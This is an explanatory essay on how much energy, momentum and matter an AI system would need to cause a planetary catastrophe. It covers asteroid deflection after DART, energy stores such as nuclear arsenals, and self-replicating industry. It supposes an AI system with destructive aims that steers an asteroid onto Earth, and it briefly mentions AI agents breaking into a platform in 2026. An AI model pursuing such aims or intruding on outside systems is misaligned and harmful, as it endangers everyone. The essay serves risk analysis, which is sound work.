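# How much energy and matter an AI system would need to cause a physical catastrophe

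## Energy, power and concentration: the quantities that set the limits

A physical catastrophe is an event that destroys by heat, impact, radiation or the rearrangement of matter, on the scale of a planet or larger. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) risk, and physicists asked about the safety of particle accelerators, have discussed several possibilities. They include an asteroid redirected towards the Earth, machines that copy themselves until they have used up a planet's surface, a nuclear fire spreading through the atmosphere, ordinary matter converting into an exotic form, a black hole growing inside the Earth, and the collapse of empty space into a state of lower energy.

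An AI system's own output is information: text, designs, commands. Information carries almost no energy. To bring about any of these events, a system would have to release energy that already sits in a store, steer something that is already moving, or get machines built that gather energy and concentrate it. The requirements differ from event to event by many powers of ten, and a few physical quantities are enough to compare them. (In the notation for such numbers, 10¹⁸ is a 1 followed by eighteen zeros and 10⁻⁶ is one millionth.)

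### Conservation laws and E = mc²

Energy, momentum and electric charge never appear from nothing and never vanish. They only move from place to place, and energy also changes form.

Energy is conserved, so if an event releases a certain number of joules (one joule is roughly the work of lifting an apple by a metre), something such as fuel, atomic nuclei, a moving rock or sunlight must have held them beforehand. A very capable AI system might find a store of energy that people have overlooked, or an easier way to release the energy in one, but it cannot get out more than the store contains.

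Momentum is mass times velocity, with direction taken into account. Because total momentum is conserved, a body cannot change its own course without pushing on something else or throwing away part of its mass. Moving an asteroid therefore requires propellant, a projectile or some other outside push. The same law determines how much of a particle's energy is usable in a collision.

Charge is conserved, so a process that creates a negative particle must also create an equal positive charge. Like charges repel, so packing charge of one sign into a small space takes more and more energy. Accelerators can accelerate and steer only charged particles because they work with electric and magnetic fields, as *LHC the guide* (2017) explains. The guide is published by CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and covers its Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the most powerful accelerator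 in the world.

Mass is a form of energy, and Einstein's equation E = mc² gives the amount. Because the speed of light, c, is about 300 million metres per second, even a small mass is equivalent to a very large amount of energy. One gram of matter, wholly converted, yields 9 × 10¹³ joules, about the energy of the bomb dropped on Nagasaki.

Nobody knows a practical way to release that much energy from ordinary matter, such as a pebble. Burning a fuel turns less than a billionth of its mass into heat. Splitting uranium converts about a thousandth, and fusing hydrogen into helium about seven thousandths. Antimatter converts completely when it meets matter, but there are no natural deposits to mine, and making it takes at least as much energy as it later releases.

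The equation also works in the other direction. A collision with enough energy can create particles that were not there before, and physicists build colliders to do this.

### Total energy, power and energy density

People often confuse three quantities that have little to do with one another. Total energy is the number of joules involved. Power is the number of joules that flow per second, measured in watts. Energy density is the number of joules per unit of volume.

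Two systems can release the same amount of energy at very different power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the Anthropic and Amazon site at New Carlisle as the largest AI data centre in November 2026, with computing hardware that could draw about 1,037 megawatts. Running at that capacity for a year, the hardware would use 3.3 × 10¹⁶ joules. A large hydrogen bomb, of about eight megatonnes, releases the same amount in a fraction of a second, while the data centre would release it over twelve months through its cooling system, warming the air.

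A process can have enormous power but involve very little energy. A laser pulse of 10¹⁵ watts has about fifty times the average power of the whole human economy. If it lasts 30 femtoseconds (3 × 10⁻¹⁴ seconds), it delivers 30 joules, about as much as a three-kilogram weight falling one metre.

Energy density matters most for the more exotic catastrophes. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues illustrated this in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, a 1999 safety study written shortly before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) began smashing gold nuclei together at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State. In response to the worry that its collisions would have more total energy than any before them, they pointed out that if total energy determined the danger, hitting a major-league fastball would be far more dangerous than any accelerator experiment.

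A fastball carries about 130 joules, some twenty million times more than a collision between two gold nuclei at RHIC, which had about six millionths of a joule. But the ball's energy is spread through about 200 cubic centimetres, while the nuclei met in a region roughly 10⁻¹⁴ metres across, so the collision had about 10³⁰ times more energy per cubic metre. CERN makes the same comparison with a hand-clap, which has much more energy than a collision of two protons but spreads it over the whole palm.

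### Particle energies, collision energy and cross section

Joules are an awkward unit for single particles, so physicists use the electronvolt, the energy an electron gains when accelerated through a potential difference of one volt. A billion electronvolts make a GeV, about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules. A proton's rest mass is equivalent to 0.938 GeV. A thousand GeV is about the kinetic energy of a flying mosquito, which CERN's *LHC Glossary* calculates for a two-milligram insect moving at 0.4 metres per second.

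Speed is a nearly useless measure of a proton's energy in this range. Protons enter the LHC with 450 GeV, already moving at 99.9998 per cent of the speed of light. Raising their energy fifteenfold increases their speed by only about two parts in a million.

Later comparisons use the LHC's record collision energy for protons as their reference point. The Particle Data Group's *High-Energy Collider Parameters* (2026) gives 6,800 GeV for each of the two beams in the LHC's third run, so two protons colliding head-on had a combined energy of 13,600 GeV. That is 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ joules, about the kinetic energy of fourteen flying mosquitoes. CERN switched the LHC off in June 2026 for an upgrade, and the rebuilt collider, due to start in 2030, will reach 14,000 GeV. The Planck energy, at which gravity between particles becomes strong, is about 10¹⁵ times the LHC's record.

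Collision energy means the energy available for making new particles, and it equals the sum of the two beams only because the protons travel in opposite directions with equal momentum. Their momenta cancel, so nothing obliges the debris to keep moving and all of the energy can go into the collision. When a fast proton hits a stationary one, the debris must carry the original momentum forward, and most of the energy goes along with it. At high energies the part that remains is approximately

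collision energy = √(2 × beam energy × rest energy of the target).

A 6,800 GeV proton that strikes a proton at rest therefore gives only about 113 GeV. To match the LHC against a stationary target, a proton would need about 10⁸ GeV. Some cosmic rays, the fast particles that reach the Earth from space, have more energy than that. Their targets are practically at rest, so comparing them with colliders requires this conversion.

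Even the collision energy can be misleading when the colliding objects are large. When two lead nuclei collide at the LHC, their total energy is about 1.1 million GeV, some eighty times that of a proton collision. But each nucleus contains 208 protons and neutrons, and the collision energy per pair is only 5,360 GeV. Jaffe and colleagues argue that the energy of the smallest constituents, the quarks and gluons inside the protons and neutrons, is a better measure of whether a collision could set off something new. By that measure, older machines had already exceeded RHIC's collision energy before it opened.

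When two heavy nuclei collide, hundreds of quarks collide at once, and the high energy density fills a larger region than it does when two protons collide. Concentration therefore has two parts, how much energy a single pair of constituents carries and how large a region reaches a given density. A process might need either or both.

Adding more particles to a beam makes collisions more frequent but does not increase the energy of any single collision. The Particle Data Group's figures imply that each LHC beam stored about 480 million joules in the collider's third run, as much as 115 kilograms of TNT, in less than a billionth of a gram of protons. That much energy could wreck equipment, but each proton still carried only 6,800 GeV into a collision.

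How often a collision produces a given result depends on the cross section, which expresses the probability of that reaction as the effective target area one particle presents to another. This probability can change with energy and from one reaction to another. Slow neutrons, for example, react with certain nuclei more readily than fast ones do, although the nuclei are the same size. According to CMS, one of the LHC's large experiments, the term dates from a time when physicists mistakenly thought of particles as tiny hard balls whose chance of being hit depended on their size.

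Physicists measure cross sections in barns. One barn is 10⁻²⁸ square metres, about the cross-sectional area of a uranium nucleus. They report a collider's output in inverse femtobarns. One inverse femtobarn is enough collisions for a process with a cross section of one femtobarn (10⁻¹⁵ barns) to happen once on average. By the end of 2025, the LHC's third run had delivered up to 340 inverse femtobarns to a single experiment. CERN's glossary entry *barn* equates five inverse femtobarns with about 500 trillion proton collisions, so 340 correspond to roughly 3 × 10¹⁶ collisions, enough for a one-femtobarn process to happen about 340 times.

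Cross sections also determine how far a particle travels through matter before it reacts. The average distance is 1/(nσ), where n is the number of targets per cubic metre and σ is the cross section. Air at sea level has about 5 × 10²⁵ nuclei per cubic metre, so a particle with a cross section of one barn travels about 200 metres on average. With a cross section of a millionth of a barn, it would travel about 200,000 kilometres through air of the same density. A reaction can release plenty of energy and still fail to spread if its products escape or cool before they react with another nucleus.

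### A scale of energies

At the large end, the quantities worth having in mind run from one building to one star.

| Source or user | Energy in one year (joules) | Average power (watts) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest AI data centre, November 2026, at full capacity | 3.3 × 10¹⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁹ |
| All data centres, 2025 | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ | 5.5 × 10¹⁰ |
| World energy supply, 2025 | 6.0 × 10²⁰ | 1.9 × 10¹³ |
| Sunlight absorbed by the Earth | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ |
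| Total output of the Sun | 1.2 × 10³⁴ | 3.8 × 10²⁶ |

The first row is an upper estimate of the energy the computing hardware uses, since few sites run at full power all year, and it excludes cooling. Epoch AI expects its capacity estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time. The figure for all data centres comes from the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, which reports that they used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 and projects 950 for 2030.

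The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) puts the world's energy supply at just over 600 exajoules (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules), 86 per cent of it from fossil fuels. Data centres' electricity use equals about 0.3 per cent of that supply. This figure understates their share a little, because it compares electricity with raw fuel, and about two-thirds of the world's energy supply is lost as waste heat.

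Both solar figures follow from one measurement. At the Earth's distance, sunlight delivers about 1,361 watts to each square metre that faces the Sun. Multiplying this by the area of the Earth's disc and subtracting the roughly 30 per cent that clouds, ice and ground reflect gives the power the Earth absorbs, 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts. Multiplying the same 1,361 watts per square metre by the area of a sphere as wide as the Earth's orbit gives the Sun's total output. The Earth absorbs the equivalent of humanity's yearly energy supply in about an hour and a half, and the Sun emits that much in under two millionths of a second.

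The gaps between the lower rows of the table leave much room for growth. In a rough research note, *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate that solar power on Earth could raise the energy people capture about 3,000-fold, and that collectors in space could raise it a further billion-fold. These estimates fit the table, since 3,000 times today's supply is about half the sunlight the Earth absorbs, and a billion times that is within a factor of ten of the Sun's output.

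Having energy does not mean being able to concentrate it. CERN estimated that the LHC would use 750 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year during its second run, or 2.7 × 10¹⁵ joules. The New Carlisle data centre at full capacity draws enough electricity to run a dozen such machines, but it could not produce a single LHC collision. That takes a 27-kilometre ring with some 9,600 magnets, the main ones held at 1.9 degrees above absolute zero. The maximum energy such a ring can reach depends on its radius and the strength of its magnets, so supplying more electricity would not raise it.

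The same three questions apply to each proposed catastrophe. How much energy does it need, and does the AI system have to supply that energy or is it already stored in the target? How concentrated must the energy be, and over how large a region? What would someone have to build, and from what materials?

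## What information alone can do: releasing or steering energy that is already there

An AI system's output carries little energy, and physicists can calculate how much. What the system could do with information alone depends on which energy stores and moving bodies it can reach, and on how hard they are to release or steer.

### The energy value of one bit

In an 1867 letter, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny being that watches the molecules of a hot gas and a cold gas and controls a hole in the wall between them. It opens the hole only to let slow molecules out of the hot gas and fast molecules out of the cold one. The hot gas gets hotter and the cold gas colder, although the being does no work, and an engine could then run on the temperature difference. This seems to break the second law of thermodynamics, under which no machine working in a cycle can draw heat from surroundings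 at a single temperature and turn it into work.

In 1929 Leo Szilard reduced Maxwell's demon to a case simple enough to solve. *Thermodynamics of Information* (Parrondo, 2023) describes the steps. A box at temperature T contains a single molecule. An operator slides a partition into the middle of the box and finds out which half the molecule is in, which is one bit of information. The partition can now serve as a piston. Knowing which half is empty, the operator attaches a weight so that it rises as the molecule's repeated collisions push the piston into that half. The molecule loses some speed with every push and regains it from the warm walls.

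The pressure of a one-molecule gas in a volume V is kT/V, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Adding up pressure times change in volume, as the gas expands from half the box to the whole of it, gives

work = ∫ (kT/V) dV, from half the volume to the full volume, = kT ln 2.

The natural logarithm of 2 is about 0.69, so at room temperature one bit of information can yield at most 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules of work on average. If the operator's reading is right only nine times out of ten, it contains about half a bit, and the maximum average work also falls by about half.

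All of this energy comes from heat in the walls. *Capturing the Demon in Szilard's Engine* (2025) disputes part of the standard account of how the cycle closes but agrees that the work comes solely from the surroundings. The bit lets the operator turn heat into work but contains no heat itself.

Even this small gain disappears once the engine runs repeatedly. After each cycle the operator's memory holds a record of where the molecule was, which the operator must clear to make room for the next one. Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that clearing a bit takes a minimum amount of work. A memory that could be in either of two states has to end up in one particular state, which is like squeezing the one-molecule gas back into half of its box. That takes at least kT ln 2 of work, which ends up as heat in the surroundings. Parrondo shows more generally that measuring and resetting together always take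 at least as much work as the engine delivers, even if one of the two steps takes none.

Blank memory is therefore a sort of fuel, though a very poor one. An engine can extract kT ln 2 of energy per blank bit by letting the bit become random, until no blank bits remain. A gigabyte is 8 × 10⁹ bits, so it yields about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules, one seven-thousandth of the kinetic energy of a flying mosquito. Heating the water for a cup of tea would use up nearly four million billion gigabytes. The meaning of the data does not affect the calculation.

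Experimenters have built Szilard engines from single electrons and from microscopic particles in light beams, and have confirmed Landauer's limit in similar systems. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) puts the energy use of ordinary computers at a billion times this minimum. *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells* (2025) reports measurements on the type of memory cell used in most computers, which stores a bit as charge on a capacitor. The cells used more energy than the limit even when the experimenters erased them extremely slowly, because nobody can prepare such a cell in thermal equilibrium. An AI system therefore uses far more energy to produce its output than anyone could recover from that output.

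### Triggers and energy sources

Messages nevertheless have large effects, because the machines or people that act on them use energy that somebody stored beforehand. An instruction can start a factory because a power station supplies the electricity and motors turn it into motion. A speech can bring a crowd onto the streets because the people in it get energy from food they have eaten.

The energy source of an event is the store or flow from which its energy comes. The trigger is the small input that releases that energy without supplying it. Maxwell's examples of such releases, in an 1873 essay on determinism and free will, include a rock balanced on a mountainside, a spark that kindles a forest, and "the little word which sets the world a fighting".

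Suppose the balanced rock is a one-tonne boulder behind a lip of stone one centimetre high, at the top of a slope that drops 500 metres. Lifting it over the lip takes about 100 joules, and its fall releases about 5 million, or 50,000 times as much. If frost wears the lip down to a millimetre, the trigger needs only 10 joules and the ratio rises to 500,000. The ratio has no upper limit, because the lip can be arbitrarily low. But the fall releases the same 5 million joules in every case, because that amount depends on the boulder's mass and the height of the slope.

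Unlike a boulder, a fire has to spread to release the stored energy. A match gives off about a thousand joules. It can light a candle, which releases about 1.7 million joules as it burns down, or start a forest fire that consumes 200,000 tonnes of wood and releases nearly 4 × 10¹⁵ joules. The forest burns because each burning tree heats the next one enough to ignite it. If the fuel is wet, too sparse or short of air, the fire goes out, however much energy remains in the fuel. So a trigger is enough only if all the stored energy is released at once or if the release of each part sets off the next.

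Large stores of energy that a slight disturbance could release are rare, because wind, lightning and small tremors usually release them before they grow large. People keep dangerous stores behind barriers such as locks, valves and procedures, some of which respond to information. In the AI incidents of 2026, such as the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, AI systems acted on outside computers without causing a large release of energy.

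### The stores that people have filled

Since the store limits the damage, the totals are worth adding up.

Nuclear weapons are the most concentrated store of this energy. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026), the nine nuclear-armed states had 9,745 warheads available for use at the start of the year, with a combined yield equal to more than 135,000 Hiroshima bombs. At 15 kilotonnes of TNT per bomb, this is about 2,000 megatonnes, or 8.5 × 10¹⁸ joules. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) gives a total of 12,187 warheads, including retired ones awaiting dismantlement.

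Fuel stocks hold more energy, though the total is less certain. The world uses roughly 5 × 10²⁰ joules of coal, oil and gas a year. If tanks, coal heaps and underground gas stores contain about two months' supply, they hold about 9 × 10¹⁹ joules. The two-month figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

The energy of water behind a dam is its mass times the strength of gravity times the height it can fall. Reservoirs hold about 7,000 cubic kilometres of water. If the average drop is 80 metres, again a rough assumption, that water stores 5.5 × 10¹⁸ joules.

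| Store or event | Energy (joules) |
|---|---|
| Water behind dams | 5.5 × 10¹⁸ |
| Nuclear warheads available for use | 8.5 × 10¹⁸ |
| Coal, oil and gas in storage | 9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Sum of these stores | 1.0 × 10²⁰ |
| Asteroid 1 km across, at 20 km per second | 3.2 × 10²⁰ |
| The impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs | 4 × 10²³ |

An asteroid one kilometre across carries about three times as much energy as all three stores together and nearly forty times as much as the nuclear arsenals. The dinosaurs' asteroid carried about four thousand times as much as the three stores together. The figure for its energy corresponds to the estimate of 100 million megatonnes in *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection*, a 2024 analysis by the charity Founders Pledge (SSSB stands for "small Solar System body").

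The amount of energy released is only a rough guide to harm. The Earth absorbs as much energy from sunlight in seventy seconds as all the usable warheads could release, but this causes no catastrophe because the sunlight is spread over half the globe. A nuclear war could kill a great many people with a small fraction of an asteroid's energy because the weapons are designed to concentrate their energy on cities. But most of the energy totaled in the table is in fuel, which is scattered over thousands of sites and burns only as fast as air can reach it.

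Coal, oil and gas still in the ground contain several hundred times as much energy as the stocks above ground, and the world's vegetation contains perhaps a hundred times as much or more. Neither can release all that energy at once, because buried fuel has no oxygen to burn with until somebody extracts it, and most living plants are too damp or too far apart for one fire to consume them all.

### Moving an asteroid

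An asteroid's energy is already in motion, so in principle someone could cause a planetary catastrophe merely by steering it.

Take a rock one kilometre across with a mass of 1.6 × 10¹² kilograms. If it hits the Earth at 20 kilometres per second, its kinetic energy is

½ × 1.6 × 10¹² kg × (20,000 m/s)² = 3.2 × 10²⁰ joules,

equal to about half of the world's energy supply for a year. In *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions*, Sagan and Ostro (1994) put the rough threshold for a global catastrophe at a diameter of 1.5 kilometres and the energy of such an impact at 100,000 megatonnes, or 4 × 10²⁰ joules. They expected it to end agriculture for a time and probably to kill more than a billion people. The one-kilometre rock is therefore close to the threshold.

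Suppose a push changes the rock's speed by one centimetre per second. To an observer who was flying alongside before the push, the rock now has a kinetic energy of ½ × 1.6 × 10¹² × (0.01)², or 8 × 10⁷ joules, about the energy in two and a half litres of petrol. Measured in joules, this small input steers a store of energy about four trillion times as large.

But the change in momentum is 1.6 × 10¹² × 0.01 = 1.6 × 10¹⁰ kg·m/s, and something else must gain equal momentum in the opposite direction. An engine that expels propellant needs a mass of it equal to the momentum divided by the exhaust speed. A good chemical rocket, with an exhaust speed of 4.5 kilometres per second, would use about 3,600 tonnes of propellant, which someone would first have to get to the asteroid. An electric engine with an exhaust speed of 30 kilometres per second would need only about 530 tonnes.

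Using less propellant takes more energy. The energy in the exhaust is half the momentum times the exhaust speed, which comes to 3.6 × 10¹³ joules for the chemical rocket and 2.4 × 10¹⁴ for the electric one. These are about 450,000 times and 3 million times the energy in the two and a half litres of petrol. Nearly all of the energy leaves with the propellant, because the propellant is so much lighter than the rock. An engineer could reduce the energy needed to the order of 10⁸ joules only by pushing against something as heavy as another asteroid.

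#### What DART achieved

In September 2022 NASA tested another method, hitting an asteroid with a spacecraft. The Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) struck Dimorphos, a 170-metre-wide asteroid that orbits the larger Didymos. Scientific American's *NASA changed an asteroid's orbital path around the sun* gives the spacecraft's mass as 570 kilograms, and *Ejecta fate and deposition in the Didymos-Dimorphos system after the DART impact* (2026) gives its speed as 6.14 kilometres per second. The spacecraft therefore had a momentum of 3.5 × 10⁶ kg·m/s and a kinetic energy of 1.1 × 10¹⁰ joules.

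An impact transfers more momentum than the spacecraft brings. It blasts debris off the surface, and the asteroid recoils from the debris as a gun recoils from a bullet. The momentum enhancement factor, β, is the total momentum that the asteroid gains divided by the momentum of the spacecraft. A β of 1 means that the debris added nothing, and above 2 the debris contributed more than the spacecraft did. *Momentum transfer coefficient constraints for the 2024 PDC25 Hypothetical Asteroid Impact Scenario* (2025) uses the standard formula for the result:

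change in the asteroid's speed ≈ β × (spacecraft mass × spacecraft speed) ÷ asteroid mass.

The DART spacecraft's collision with Dimorphos shortened the asteroid's twelve-hour orbit around Didymos by 33 minutes. From the new orbit, Cheng, Agrusa and Barbee (2023), in *Momentum Transfer from the DART Mission Kinetic Impact on Asteroid Dimorphos*, calculated that the asteroid had slowed by 2.7 millimetres per second. They could only narrow β, the asteroid's change in momentum divided by the spacecraft's momentum, to between 2.2 and 4.9, because nobody had measured Dimorphos's mass.

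Later results fall at the lower end. A team led by Rahil Makadia timed when Didymos passed in front of stars and detected a change in the pair's motion around the Sun. *Direct detection of an asteroid's heliocentric deflection* (2026) gives this change as 11.7 micrometres per second and puts β for that motion at 2.0 ± 0.3. The team also found that Dimorphos is less dense than many had assumed. This explains the lower enhancement, because a lighter body needs less momentum to slow down by the same amount. According to NASA, the pair's 770-day orbit around the Sun changed by 0.15 seconds.

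In November 2026 Song, Yu and colleagues, in *DART ejecta reveal the recoil momentum budget of a kinetic impact*, reached a similar figure, a β of 2.13 ± 0.19, from the debris itself. They reconstructed the cloud in three dimensions from spacecraft and Hubble images and added up the momentum of its particles, without assuming a mass for Dimorphos. In a representative version of their model, debris faster than one metre per second made up only 4 per cent of the ejected mass but supplied 71 per cent of the extra push. The European Space Agency's Hera spacecraft can now check their prediction of Dimorphos's density. The spacecraft's first close-up images, in The Planetary Society's *Hera's first close-up images of Didymos and Dimorphos* (2026), show the crater that DART left.

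With Song and colleagues' value of β, the DART collision delivered about 7.5 × 10⁶ kg·m/s of momentum. Changing the speed of the one-kilometre rock by one centimetre per second would take more than two thousand such impacts. The obstacle is momentum rather than energy, since DART's kinetic energy was over a hundred times the 8 × 10⁷ joules that the rock would gain.

#### Lead time and near misses

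A small change in an asteroid's speed matters only if its effect has time to add up. Speeding up or slowing down along its path also changes the asteroid's orbital period, and for a nearly circular orbit this makes its position shift about three times as fast as the change in speed alone would. A change of one centimetre per second therefore shifts the asteroid by about 950 kilometres a year, or by the Earth's radius in just under seven years. Doubling the lead time halves the change in speed needed.

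Those figures suit a defender, who wants to turn a hit into a miss. An attacker would have to start from a rock that is going to miss, and the required push grows with the size of the miss. Suppose that the one-kilometre rock will pass at the distance of the Moon, about 384,000 kilometres, in twenty years' time. Bringing it onto the Earth then takes a change of about 20 centimetres per second. The rock gains 3 × 10¹⁰ joules, only about three times DART's kinetic energy, but the momentum is that of more than 40,000 DART impacts. (An earlier pass close to a planet can magnify a small push. It magnifies any error in the push as well.)

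Aiming is harder still. The Earth's gravity pulls passing objects inwards, which at these speeds makes the target about a fifth wider than the planet. The rock must still arrive within some 7,700 kilometres of the Earth's centre after being shifted by 384,000, so the push must be right to within about 2 per cent. Four years after DART, the best estimate of β still has an uncertainty of 9 per cent, and nobody could have predicted it nearly that well before the impact. One round of collisions would therefore not be enough, and somebody would have to track the rock afterwards and push it again.

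Smaller asteroids are easier to move and far more common. One 100 metres across has a thousandth of the mass of one a kilometre across, so two or three impacts like DART's would change its speed by a centimetre per second. It also carries a thousandth of the energy, about 77 megatonnes, which is about one and a half times the yield of the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. An impact of that size could destroy a region but would not be a planetary catastrophe.

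### Sagan and Ostro's warning

Carl Sagan, an astronomer at Cornell University, and Steven Ostro, an asteroid specialist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, were among the first scientists to work through the danger in detail. They wrote when some weapons laboratories were proposing to develop nuclear explosives for deflecting asteroids. They objected that any technology that could move an asteroid off a collision course could also move one onto one. They conceded that steering an asteroid towards the Earth is harder, but not by orders of magnitude.

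Astronomers then knew of about 100 asteroids of around one kilometre that cross the Earth's orbit. Sagan and Ostro estimated that only about one of these in a century would pass close enough for anyone to deflect it into the Earth. For one of the best candidates, they and two colleagues calculated that nuclear explosions with a total yield of about 60 megatonnes would be enough, which is less than a thousandth of the energy they gave for a catastrophic impact. They also thought that about 2,000 such asteroids existed. If surveys made for defence found nearly all of them, the same proportion would give an attacker a usable near miss about every five years instead of once a century.

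Sagan and Ostro put the chance of a natural impact large enough to disrupt civilisation at one in a few thousand per century. They thought a finished deflection system was probably much more likely to be misused, since people such as Hitler and Stalin had controlled modern states. A survey would normally give decades of warning, so humanity would lose very little by waiting to build a deflection system until it found a real threat. The comparison depends on the probability of misuse, which they supported with historical examples but no calculation.

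Sagan and Ostro also saw practical difficulties for an attacker. A single push that changed the asteroid's velocity by more than about one metre per second would break it up. Because the yield of an explosion and the strength of the rock are both uncertain, the only sensible method is to "herd" the asteroid with a series of smaller explosions and track it after each one. Other countries might notice such a campaign, although Sagan and Ostro doubted that anyone would pay to watch for explosions 300 million kilometres away.

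The Founders Pledge analysis, the fullest of the replies, traces the idea back to Dandridge Cole and Donald Cox's 1964 book *Islands in Space* and concludes that Sagan overstated the risk. Its main physical argument is that defence is easier than attack, because an attacker has to hit one small target while a defender can push the asteroid anywhere except towards the Earth. An attack also requires deflection technology, so a defender may have it too, and the asteroid's long flight leaves time to undo the attacker's work.

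This argument is sound, and the 2 per cent margin in the example above supports it, but it assumes that someone is watching and has a spacecraft ready. Sagan and Ostro advised against building any deflection system until a natural threat appeared, which would leave the Earth without a defence if someone else secretly built such a system. A defender also has to act early, because the required push grows as the remaining time shrinks. In the last year before impact, moving a one-kilometre rock aside by the radius of the Earth requires changing its velocity by about 7 centimetres per second, which would take about 15,000 impacts like DART's.

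Other replies concern motive. *Space Weapons, Earth Wars*, a study by the American policy research organisation RAND that the Founders Pledge analysis quotes, found that someone willing to wait a month or two could routinely find asteroids with the effect of ordinary nuclear weapons. However, the impact would come months after the decision at best. States that already have nuclear weapons would gain little, and anyone able to move an asteroid could build simpler weapons of mass destruction at lower cost. The political scientist Daniel Deudney thinks the danger would become more plausible if people settled other parts of the Solar System, because an impact on Earth might not harm the settlers.

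Some of these replies apply to an AI system better than others. An army wants weapons that are quick and selective and that leave something worth conquering. An AI system with destructive aims need not care about any of this, and it might be willing to wait for decades. It would still need the same momentum and accuracy, and a rock that happened to be passing. It would also need rockets, launch sites and years of undisturbed work in space, which a message can supply only if people or machines act on it. The argument that other means of destruction take fewer resources is not very reassuring, but it applies to an AI system as much as to a terrorist group.

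### An energy industry like anyone else's

An asteroid on course for a near miss needs only a small push to hit the Earth, because the Sun's gravity and the history of the Solar System have already put it on a path that passes close by. Without a near miss, the asteroid needs a much larger push. To change the one-kilometre rock's speed by one kilometre per second instead of a few centimetres per second, a chemical rocket would have to burn about 400 million tonnes of propellant, part of it to push the propellant not yet burned. No one could launch that much from the Earth. Sagan and Ostro mention that an engine could throw out pieces of the asteroid instead, but then somebody would have to build a mine and a large power plant there.

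To cause a catastrophe that needs more energy than existing stores and flows can provide, an AI system would need an energy industry, as people do. It would have to collect energy from sunlight, fuels, the Earth's heat and radioactive elements, or the tides. It would also need equipment to convert that energy and carry it to where it would be used, and some would be lost as heat at every stage.

Better engineering can reduce the losses, within limits. *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon*, a 2025 tutorial, uses the second law of thermodynamics to derive a result of the French engineer Sadi Carnot. No engine that runs on heat can be more efficient than 1 − (cold temperature ÷ hot temperature), with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. For steam at 600 degrees Celsius and cooling water at 30 degrees, the limit is 65 per cent. Good coal-fired power stations reach about 45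 per cent. No designer, however intelligent, could build an engine working between those temperatures that got 50 per cent more work from the same fuel than these stations do.

Greater intelligence could do more to make building faster and cheaper. An AI system might find better sites, design cheaper solar panels, or run construction with fewer delays than any human company. It might also control equipment that other people had built. But none of this changes the amounts of energy involved. The largest AI data centre, running at full capacity, would take nearly ten thousand years to use as much energy as the one-kilometre asteroid carries, and the whole world's energy supply would take about six months to match it. To use more energy than the present economy handles, a system would have to get new capacity built, which takes materials and time. This conclusion rests on known physics, and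 it would fail if a large undiscovered store of energy existed or if someone could release energy from empty space.

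## Self-replicating machines, waste heat and the dismantling of planets

New industry grows slowly today because it needs workers, who can't be manufactured, as well as machines. If machines could do all the work, including making more machines, industry could grow as bacteria do, with each generation building the next. In *The Industrial Explosion*, a rough research note from the institute Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect a network of factories whose machines make parts for other machines and can together reproduce the whole network, so no single robot would have to copy itself.

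### Counting the doublings

This kind of growth is exponential, so the total doubles at regular intervals. The Earth absorbs roughly 6,000 times as much power from sunlight as humanity uses. Since 2¹² is 4,096 and 2¹³ is 8,192, energy use would have to double between 12 and 13 times to equal all of that sunlight. If it grew by 2.3 per cent a year, each doubling would take about 30 years, and reaching that level would take about 380 years. If it doubled every year, it would reach that level in less than 13 years.

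Most of the growth happens near the end. Energy use is still less than 2 per cent of the sunlight six doublings before the finish. The starting point makes little difference compared with the length of a doubling, because a system that began with a thousandth of today's industry would need only ten more doublings.

### What sets the doubling time

Suppose a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and delivers 10 megajoules a day, so that it generates the energy used to make it in ten days. If all of that energy goes into making new panels, the number of panels doubles in about a week (ten days multiplied by ln 2, or about 0.69). It cannot double faster, even if labour and machinery cost nothing. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving with a doctorate in physics, gives this example in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* (2026).

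Today's large solar installations take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to build them, mainly because manufacturers build them to last for decades. Binder instead designs a panel to last one year. It is a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, which a machine rolls out over the ground. With batteries and a 1,000-kilometre transmission line, the system takes about ten days to generate as much energy as was used to build it.

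The energy used to build factories lengthens the doubling time. An aluminium smelting cell must run for 16 days to process as much energy as went into building it, and a plant for silicon power devices must run for 151. This hardly matters in a slow economy, because factories last for decades, but in one that doubles within weeks, most factories are too new to have reached that point. Transport adds to the delay, since the energy used to make a shipment of metal contributes nothing to growth while the metal travels. After allowing for both, Binder finds that the energy supply could double in ten days to a month, even if materials wait up to twelve days at each step of the supply chain.

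Scarce elements become a problem later. The design would use up the known reserves of iodine and caesium at around 10¹⁴ watts, about five times today's energy supply, and those of tin near 10¹⁵. Seawater contains more iodine, and other cell designs might do without caesium. Land also runs out, since panels covering all of it would deliver about 6 × 10¹⁵ watts, some 300 times today's supply. Reaching that level would take a little over eight doublings, and the remaining four doublings would need panels at sea or much better panels.

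These figures apply only to the energy supply. Robots and computer chips have longer supply chains, and Binder concedes that these may limit growth more than energy does. The design also depends on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale, and on a battery catalyst that has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests.

### Estimates for an industry run by robots

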